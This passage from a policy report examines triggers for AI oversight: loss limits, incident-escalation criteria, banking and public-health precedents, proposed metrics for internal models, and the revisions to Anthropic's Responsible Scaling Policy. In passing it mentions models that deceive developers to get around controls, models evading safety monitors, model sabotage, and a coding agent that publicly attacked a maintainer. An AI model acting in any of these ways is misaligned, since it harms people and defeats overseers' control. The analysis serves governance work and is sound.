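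In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent). A limit could therefore halve the pace at most, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Under a real limit, developers would also move money into post-training, which could make the remaining progress faster than it was in the data.

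Half speed would still give an office more time to build its safeguards. Kaplan's figures are strongest as evidence against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki had asked for other measurements as well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from METR, which evaluates AI models, that perplexity is a better guide to the pace of progress than compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. More efficient pretraining lowers perplexity without changing the FLOP count.

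The practical obstacle to a shared limit on loss may be that companies' figures are hard to compare. Faisal reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two loss curves but not their heights. To share a numerical limit, developers would need to measure loss on the same text, and someone would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

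Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors to work inside the companies, since outsiders can't test unreleased models. These measures track the danger more directly than loss does, but they bring back the weaknesses of evaluations, and there is no agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up research. A fixed delay could avoid some of these problems. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Such a rule requires only a date and a decision about which models count as frontier models.

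### Incidents

An incident is the most direct evidence of danger, but it comes later than the other triggers. Rules that respond to incidents also need a way to identify the serious ones, and *Trust but Verify* predicts that incidents will grow in both number and consequence.

Gomez and colleagues tried to find out how well such sorting works. They started with 27 possible considerations and kept those that recurred in other fields and that an assessor could realistically judge. They left out whether anyone intended the harm, for example, because people rarely know this early on. The assessor works through eight criteria in order:

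1. Did AI help to cause the event, and how certain is that?
2. Does existing law put the event out of scope, as it may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these means immediate escalation.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
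5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it at least level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Severe harm that crosses borders leads to escalation. A revealing near miss, or a less severe event that matters to several countries, leads to an alert. The assessor discards events that fail the first two checks or that meet none of the later conditions.

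| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A state-sponsored group linked to China used Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made sexualised images of real people, including minors, with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Researchers opened an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
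| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
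| A GRU-linked network of more than 280 websites fed disinformation into AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as the espionage case, which escalated at once. The two Russian cases escalated because the assessors could connect related events, show that they crossed borders and judge the damage hard to reverse. Moltbook had caused only moderate harm, but it met the near-miss criterion because the exposed database held 1.5 million access tokens.

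Which cases are discarded depends heavily on definitions. The first criterion excluded the school shooting because AI could have helped detect the attack but had no part in causing it. Many people would still want an AI regulator to hear about a company that had flagged a future killer's conversations and told nobody. The decision to discard the ricin case could change as soon as investigators found evidence that a chatbot had helped.

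The results for Grok and ChatGPT are less secure than they appear in the table. Gomez and colleagues explain that both escalated because the assessors grouped many small harms and judged the total to be severe. But they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to add these scores up. The escalation evidently took some judgement beyond the written scale.

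The framework's own designers also ran this test. They chose the incidents, decided in a walkthrough how each would fare, and varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome changed. They acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every risk and that other assessors might decide differently. They also had no independent list of correct answers. The exercise is good at exposing gaps in the rules, but it can't show how often the rules would fail in practice.

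### Why incident rules miss things

Gomez and colleagues compared their results with existing law as of April 2026 and found four recurring weaknesses, one of which is requiring confirmed harm before a trigger applies. By their reading, SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act likewise requires harm in all four of its categories of serious incident, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. The only trigger they found that works without confirmed harm is a clause in SB 53 about models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

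A developer may detect the theft of a model's weights but never learn what the thieves did with them. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend escalating early when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. International health rules already require early escalation for a single case of smallpox.

Another weakness is judging each event alone. At the peak, Grok's users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, while millions together reach level 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents up. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks at financial firms, does require firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause.

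Some thresholds are also impossible to apply. Under the AI Act, infringing EU obligations that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident. To use this as a trigger, a developer would have to list all those obligations, work out what infringes each one and find signs of infringement in its own data. SB 53's thresholds are exact but very high numbers, and DORA's fall between these two extremes.

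| Law | Thresholds that Gomez and colleagues compare |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to a person's health; infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights |
| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| DORA | More than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected; more than 24 hours' duration; at least two EU countries affected; more than €100,000 in financial impact |

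Gomez and colleagues describe a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but would fall below both of SB 53's thresholds. Whether this is a defect depends on the law's purpose. If legislators wanted to deal only with catastrophes, SB 53 is right to leave such a breach out, and a lower threshold would give officials a new kind of problem to handle. The same applies to several other gaps on the list. Closing them would let officials detect more harm but would often widen their mandate, so whoever granted the mandate should decide whether to do it.

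Finally, some harm has no beginning or end. OpenAI's figure of 500,000 users a week, about 0.07 per cent of the total, describes a continuing condition. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment, roughly a loss of people's independent judgement, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A rule that requires a distinct event never fires for such harm, while one that treats the harm as an incident fires constantly, and officials soon learn to ignore it.

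For these cases Gomez and colleagues propose watching for change. Banks expect some losses from fraud and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance, and AI regulators could do the same with psychological harm. Companies would first have to agree on categories, since OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" only partly overlap. They would then need to measure continuously, because they now publish only occasional snapshots. Regulators could set a tolerance only after both steps, and could then respond to a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a rate above a fixed level.

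A trigger based on the rate of harm can miss a gradual rise if regulators update the normal rate each year. Suppose they allow each year's rate to be up to 15 per cent above the previous year's. If the rate grows by 10 per cent a year, the trigger never fires, yet the rate doubles in a little over seven years. A fixed baseline avoids this, but any harm already present when measurement began counts as normal. And if the rate holds steady while the number of users doubles, twice as many people suffer harm without setting off the trigger. Regulators therefore need to limit the total number of people harmed as well as the rate.

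All incident rules are limited by what people can observe and are willing to report. Developers usually see the first signs of danger but have the least reason to report them. Hospitals and police see the harm but often not its cause. Gomez and colleagues take this as an argument for mandatory reporting, and found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses. Even full reports from developers would miss some incidents. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the GRU campaigns, which data from AI systems would not have revealed.

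### Using several triggers together

Each kind of trigger misses something different, so a rule can combine them. The result depends on whether the rule requires any one trigger to fire or all of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Each of two triggers misses 20 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged, of 50 | Harmless models flagged, of 950 |
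|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 40 | 95 |
| Either trigger is enough | 48 | about 180 |
| Both triggers must fire | 32 | about 10 |

The "either" rule suits a measure that imposes only a light burden, such as a report, where the main concern is to miss nothing. A mistaken halt would burden everyone heavily, so the "both" rule is a better fit for halts.

Assuming that triggers fail independently is optimistic, however. Compute and perplexity both miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, so both could fail to flag a model like o3. Compute and incident reports are more likely to fail for different reasons. A legislature that wants a second trigger as a backup should choose one that depends on different data, preferably from someone other than the developer.

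## How are staged responses built, and how have they worked in banking and public health?

A trigger determines when a measure becomes due. Someone still has to decide whether a model has met the condition, act by some date, hear the developer's objections and eventually lift the measure. For each step, a complete staged response therefore specifies a trigger, a standard of evidence, a named decision-maker, a deadline, a route of appeal and a de-escalation rule.

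### What each step needs

The standard of evidence can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the AI Safety Office tests a model on 200 novices. Of the 100 who have the model's help, 46 finish the laboratory exercise, compared with 20 of the 100 who have only a search engine. The ratio is 2.3, above the audit threshold of two, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.6. The developer must admit an auditor if the law uses the best estimate, but not if it requires the whole interval to lie above two. To meet that stricter standard at the same success rates, the office would have to test about 1,000 novices in each group. The lower standard is suitable for an audit, but a halt calls for the higher one because a mistaken halt does more harm.

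In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask AI companies to name a person with the authority to stop a system, not a committee or a job title. They also want the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. They would rather a company say it has never stopped anything than describe its process.

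Officials miss deadlines, so a rule that sets one needs to specify what happens if nobody acts. If a halt takes effect unless the director objects within ten days, it will go ahead even when she is too overworked or frightened to act, whereas a halt that requires her signature will not. Appeals raise a similar problem. A halt that lapses whenever a developer appeals will rarely last a week, but one that continues through a two-year court case may ruin a company that was in the right.

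The standard for de-escalation should be somewhat stricter than the standard for avoiding escalation in the first place. A model whose true ratio is close to two will score 1.9 in one test and 2.1 in the next, so without a margin or a repeat test, auditors would arrive and leave because of measurement noise.

Steps also differ in how much choice they leave officials. In an automatic system, the law ties each step to an indicator's reading, and the official only checks the reading. Under guided discretion, a published indicator determines which step is recommended, but an official decides whether to take it and gives reasons. Automatic steps are hard to delay for political convenience, but they are only as good as the indicator. Under guided discretion, officials can compensate for a poor indicator if they are willing to act.

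### Prompt corrective action

American bank law since 1991 comes close to the automatic type. Before then, supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with troubled banks. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sampled 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. It found that in about half, supervision neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of the problem.

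Congress responded in December 1991 with "prompt corrective action". The trigger is capital, which is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the fund that insures them. Supervisors compare capital with total assets (the leverage ratio) and with assets weighted by risk. eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, the current rule for national banks, sets these levels, and the U.S. Code attaches the consequences:

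| Category | Total risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No payout to owners that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | The same |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | A recovery plan, limits on growth, and no acquisitions, branches or new business without approval |
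| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one forceful measure, such as a compulsory share sale or merger; no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Not used | Closure within 90 days, or a written case for something better |

Two other risk-based ratios work the same way. A bank must reach the top level on every ratio to count as well capitalized, and falling below the adequately capitalized minimum on any one makes it undercapitalized.

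By law, an undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit its recovery plan, and the supervisor generally has 60 days to rule on it. A bank that submits no acceptable plan faces the measures for the next category down. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan until the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters.

Most of the design effort went into the last step. Within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalized, its supervisor must appoint a conservator, or a receiver to take over the bank and wind it up. The supervisor can choose another course only if it documents why that course is better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. The decision expires after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized,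 on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that meets a list of conditions, including positive net worth, and that the heads of both agencies certify as viable.

Officials therefore keep some discretion, but they have to use it in writing and keep renewing it, and if they do nothing, the bank is closed. Dismissed executives can petition the supervisor within ten days, with a hearing within 30 days of the petition and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. They have to prove that keeping them would materially strengthen the bank. Supervisors can also use their judgement to speed up intervention. After giving notice and a chance of a hearing, they can treat an unsafe bank as if it were one category lower, although only the capital figure can put a bank in the lowest category.

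### What happened in 2008

Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004 as the economy grew, and the law faced no severe test until the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. At the end of the period, another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and neither undercapitalized nor on the problem list. A further 25 banks failed without ever being classified as undercapitalized.

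Going through the process made little difference to the size of the losses. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of assets at the failed banks that had been through it and 29.1 per cent at the 25 that had not. After allowing for the banks' condition before failure, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This comparison covers only banks that failed, so it probably understates the law's benefits. FDIC officials said many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, and a bank that survives for that reason isn't counted in it. Officials also said the 90-day rule gave them time to find buyers and get higher bids, and helped state supervisors close banks despite pressure to wait. Still, Congress wanted to prevent losses to the fund, which fell from about $51 billion at the start of 2007 to almost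 $21 billion below zero at the end of 2009.

The main fault was that the trigger relied on capital, which falls late. When a borrower stops paying, the bank's bad loans rise first, its earnings suffer next, and its capital falls only when it recognises the loss. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2 per cent of assets at the banks that would later fail and 1 per cent at comparable healthy banks. Yet in 2006 and 2007, an average of fewer than ten banks a quarter were undercapitalized. Once capital fell, it fell fast, and nearly half of the banks that failed after entering the process had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less.

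Supervisors usually knew a bank was in trouble well before it failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5 per cent had been on a watch list in the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Supervisors had the power to act during those months but often took no enforcement action, or took it only in the final days. The law worked as written, but it started too late, after a period in which supervisors could choose whether to act and often waited.

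GAO recommended additional triggers, such as ones based on bad loans or heavy lending to one sector. It acknowledged that these would sometimes force healthy banks to take costly measures. GAO reports that the agencies instead raised the capital ratios in 2013 and had added no other kind of trigger by mid-2015.

The omission still mattered almost eight years later, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023 at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO, but other signs of trouble were clear. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) notes that Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 per cent from 2019 to 2021 and Signature's by 134 per cent, against a median of 33 per cent at similar banks. Supervisors had raised concerns as early as 2018, but GAO found that the FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature until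 the day before it failed. The Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating such concerns often lacked measurable criteria. GAO again asked for triggers that don't depend on capital. Congress had not acted on this by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures.

An AI rule triggered only by confirmed harm takes effect late, much like a banking rule triggered only by a fall in capital. The US banking record also suggests that a watch list can substitute for an earlier trigger only if it comes with a duty to act.

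### The countercyclical buffer

An industry group told GAO that prompt corrective action makes downturns worse, because banks have to preserve their capital just when they need to use it. After the crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors that sets international banking standards, tried to solve this problem with a capital requirement that rises in good times and falls in bad ones. The requirement is meant to give banks extra capital before a crisis, which they can use to absorb losses and keep lending.

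The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives a formula for a suggested rate. An authority divides all credit to households and non-financial companies by GDP and subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap *g*, in percentage points. If *g* is 2 or less, the suggested buffer is zero. If *g* is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. In between, it is

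2.5% × (*g* − 2) / 8

For example, if credit is 156 per cent of GDP and the trend is 150 per cent, the gap is 6 percentage points and the guide rate is 1.25 per cent. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra €2.5 billion of capital.

The committee chose this gap because it best signalled past banking crises among the indicators compared. But the gap can mislead because it also widens when GDP falls. Suppose credit is 150 per cent of GDP, in line with its trend, and GDP then falls by 5 per cent while credit stays the same. The ratio rises to about 158 per cent. If the trend barely moves, the guide rate rises from zero to about 1.8 per cent, which would have banks raise capital in a recession even though credit has not grown.

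For this reason the committee left the decision to national authorities. They have to publish the guide rate and explain their decisions, but they don't have to base those decisions mainly on the guide. They should announce increases up to 12 months ahead, while cuts take effect at once. Supervisors in other countries are expected to apply the host country's buffer, up to 2.5 per cent, to their own banks' lending in that country, so that foreign banks can't undercut domestic ones.

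Authorities have not followed the guide closely. In Britain, the boom before 2008 had pulled the statistical trend so far up that the gap stayed well below zero for years afterwards. The guide rate was therefore zero, but the Bank of England raised the buffer to 1 per cent in 2018. The United States kept its buffer at zero throughout the 2010s. When Covid-19 arrived, many countries released their buffers, the first widespread use of the tool in a downturn. The episode is weak evidence of how well the buffer works, because governments were also supporting borrowers directly and the shock didn't come from a credit boom.

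*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the indicator, accepting many of the criticisms but finding it a robust single signal of financial vulnerability across a large set of countries and crises. This makes the gap reasonable as a guide that officials can overrule, but a poor basis for an automatic rule. Authorities now also have a narrower sectoral buffer, which applies only to one type of lending, such as home loans. BIS, the international bank for central banks, publishes guidance on it.

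The Basel timetable would be a mistake for frontier AI. A sudden increase in capital requirements can sharply reduce bank lending, so regulators give banks up to a year's notice before raising them but can lower them quickly. With AI, the urgent case is a model that has just become dangerous, and capability could grow several times over during a year's notice.

### The International Health Regulations

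Public health depends on governments to report their own outbreaks, often at some cost to themselves. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that covers nearly every country and took its current form in 2005, a government that detects an unusual health event has 48 hours to assess it. It asks four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
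3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. A cluster of severe, unexplained pneumonia qualifies on the first two questions, before anyone knows whether it spreads. The government must also report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza, regardless of the answers.

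Governments have good reason not to report an outbreak, since other countries may close their borders to travellers and goods. The International Health Regulations therefore let the WHO act on information from other sources and ask the government to verify it, with a first reply due within 24 hours. An AI regulator could use a similar power, because developers also have reasons not to report problems.

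Notification is close to automatic, but the WHO's director-general has discretion over the next step, declaring a "public health emergency of international concern." The director-general may do so if an extraordinary event endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response, but must first consult a committee of outside experts. No case count or other number forces a declaration. The recommendations that follow are not binding, and they expire after three months unless the director-general renews them.

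In 2014 this discretion led to a long delay. Guinea confirmed its Ebola outbreak in March, and in late June Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity working there, said the epidemic was out of control. WHO's director-general declared an emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. Internal emails later showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried about antagonising the affected governments and harming their economies. An earlier declaration would have brought attention and advice but no guaranteed money or staff, so nobody can say how many lives it would have saved.

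An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2015 suggested an intermediate level of alert, so that the WHO could raise the alarm without declaring a full emergency. When countries amended the Regulations in 2024, they added a level at the top instead. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease must have spread widely across several countries, exceeded the capacity of their health systems, and caused substantial social or economic disruption, though for each of these three conditions a high risk is enough. It must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving whole governments and societies.

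The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The "high risk" wording is useful because it lets the director-general act before the damage is done. But the new level does little to prevent a repeat of 2014, when the director-general declared an international emergency too late. The director-general still has to find that an international emergency exists before calling it a pandemic emergency.

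### A Basel system for AI

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes applying the banking design to AI systems that companies use internally. "Macro-prudential" rules deal with risks that build up across a whole industry. For example, if the same jailbreak works on two companies' models in one reporting period, each company may miss the pattern, but a coordinator who receives reports from both would notice it. Under the proposal, a government clearinghouse would pass such reports to expert groups with prepared plans, and three metrics would determine how much protection each model needs.

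Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the compute used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy, and *R* is its reach into other systems and users. Both *A* and *R* range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have attacked the model in tests:

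CRTH = Σ *hᵢ* × *ιᵢ* × *αᵢ*

For each group of testers *i*, *h* is the number of hours, *ι* is the group's independence and *α* is its access to the model. Access ranges from 0.2 for an ordinary user to 1 for full access to the weights. The third metric, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. Mehta gives no exact formula for it.

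An appendix works through a hypothetical "Model X", which took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and is used by about 400 researchers inside a leading company. Its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, so its ECAR, the product of these three figures, is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the estimates are uncertain and the coordinator uses the top of each range, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This raises ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ boundary, and moves the model from a lower tier to the strictest one.

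Models in that tier need at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X falls well short, and its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The company must therefore isolate the model's network, stop the model from writing to the software pipeline that feeds the company's products, add no users or tools, and give independent evaluators access.

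Mehta calls the weights and thresholds illustrative, and nobody has calibrated them, yet the result is sensitive to them. If the company's own team had an independence weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the same tests would add up to 1,008 hours and Model X would pass. To make up the missing 412 hours by itself, the safety institute would need 1,030 more hours with its present access but only 412 with full access. This gives the company a reason to grant fuller access, which is a strength of the formula.

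A less obvious problem with ECAR is that it measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so a model's score falls when a rival builds a more autonomous one. If a new system doubled the top level, Model X's upper estimate for *A* would drop from 0.85 to about 0.43 and its ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X would then leave the strictest tier without having become any safer. If every company's models became twice as autonomous at once, no model's score would change.

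This matters because Mehta also wants to tighten requirements across the industry when capability grows quickly. A Capability Surge Index, based mainly on the recent rate of change in the leading companies' combined ECAR, would serve the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but would keep the final decision. Requirements would relax when progress slowed, which might make them easier to defend politically. The index as defined could miss a general rise in autonomy, though Mehta supplements it with results from dangerous-capability tests and progress on standard tests of AI agents.

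The proposal combines these slow-moving buffers with sudden triggers. The buffers follow recent averages, over weeks to a few quarters, so a company gains little by holding down its score on a single day. But if a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold fixed in advance, controls tighten at once, whatever the average. Prompt corrective action has never had an equivalent trigger for a bank whose capital looks sound but which is in danger for another reason. Supervisors may downgrade such a bank but are not required to.

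Companies would have reason to game the metrics, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. To limit this, the Basel rules bar a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits of the difference.

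Mehta sets out several limits of the banking analogy. There are no accounts of AI capability that auditors can check as they would a bank's balance sheet. Nobody constantly reprices an AI model's risk the way investors and depositors reprice a bank's. Once a misaligned system has spread, no institution can step in as a central bank does when it lends to a failing bank. A critic could add that ratios and tiers would give false assurance by making guesses look rigorous. Mehta replies that pilot exercises would test and correct the metrics before anyone relied on them. The pilot would have to be voluntary, because the US agencies that Mehta suggests for the job have no power to demand incident reports.

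The worked example also sets no deadline for the independent evaluation or for the coordinator's reassessment of Model X's tier, and the model stays under restrictions until both are finished. American bank law set out its deadlines with great care. Mehta would let courts review escalation decisions, but if the evaluators were merely slow, the company would have no decision to challenge.

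## What happened when AI companies set triggers for themselves?

Congress wrote the triggers for failing banks, and supervisors applied them. An AI company with its own safety policy writes the triggers, applies them, and is also the company subject to them. It picks the thresholds, tests whether its models have reached them, pays for the safeguards if they have, and can rewrite the policy when it likes. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and by early 2026 GovAI counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

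### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to early 2026

The RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. More capable models required higher levels, with stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank until it knew more about such models. If it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, it would pause development and deployment.

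GovAI traces how an exception in a footnote to Anthropic's policy changed between versions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, allowed it if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. Because several companies were building models of similar strength, this situation was far more likely than the emergency in the first version.

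Anthropic (2026) logs every revision on a public page, along with the lapses it found in its own compliance. In the first year it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The October 2024 version extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may be true, but if capability doubles every six months, it can now double between tests rather than grow by about 40 per cent. Anthropic had also promised a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in training scale. In one domain it had not designed its tests to establish that margin, because nobody could predict capabilities well enough. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

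Some revisions made the policy stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons. But on 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Later that month Anthropic switched on ASL-3 for the first time.

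Still, ASL-3 is the best evidence that a company's own trigger can work. To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It applied them before it knew whether its models had crossed the threshold. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also credits the RSP with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

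Anthropic could act on suspicion alone because the cost of ASL-3 was reasonable. The next trigger for AI research was harder to handle this way. According to GovAI, it covered any model that could fully do the job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy and dropped the threshold.

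### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Implied if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptable | No such commitment |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do |
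| Theft of weights by states | Protection required at a higher level | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research | Affirmative case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | One higher threshold: a model that compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Other hazards | Radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations under assessment | All three dropped; sabotage by a model added |
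| Reporting | Reports on particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months on overall risk, including some models used only inside the company |
| Competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if theirs are weaker | Anthropic will try to match theirs if they are better and cost about the same |

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. It kept an officer responsible for compliance, an anonymous channel for staff, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its main procedures. It did not weaken any safeguard already in operation.

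The new policy changes the default for how Anthropic responds to competitors. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, and to lower them it would have had to invoke a footnote that let it do without a safeguard its rivals lacked. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds more if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead, so inaction leaves the weaker requirement in force.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, without restoring the pause. Version 3.1 clarified that the AI research threshold refers to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not to the productivity of researchers. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to. Under Version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, can now request an outside review of a Risk Report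 and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in force from 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

### A broken promise?

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company does little if its rivals carry on. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each run an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls only to 7.8 per cent, and that developer loses customers, influence and the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The benefit is smaller still if the developer that pauses is the most careful and so poses less risk than the others. But if every developer reasons this way and none pauses, the risk stays at 9.6 per cent.

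Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold in its RSP would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. It concedes that this mostly didn't happen, partly because test results near the thresholds were too ambiguous to convince anyone else, and partly because American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company also couldn't achieve the highest level of model-weight security, meant to stop the most capable states, without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought that would go against the purpose of the policy. The old thresholds had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had met them.

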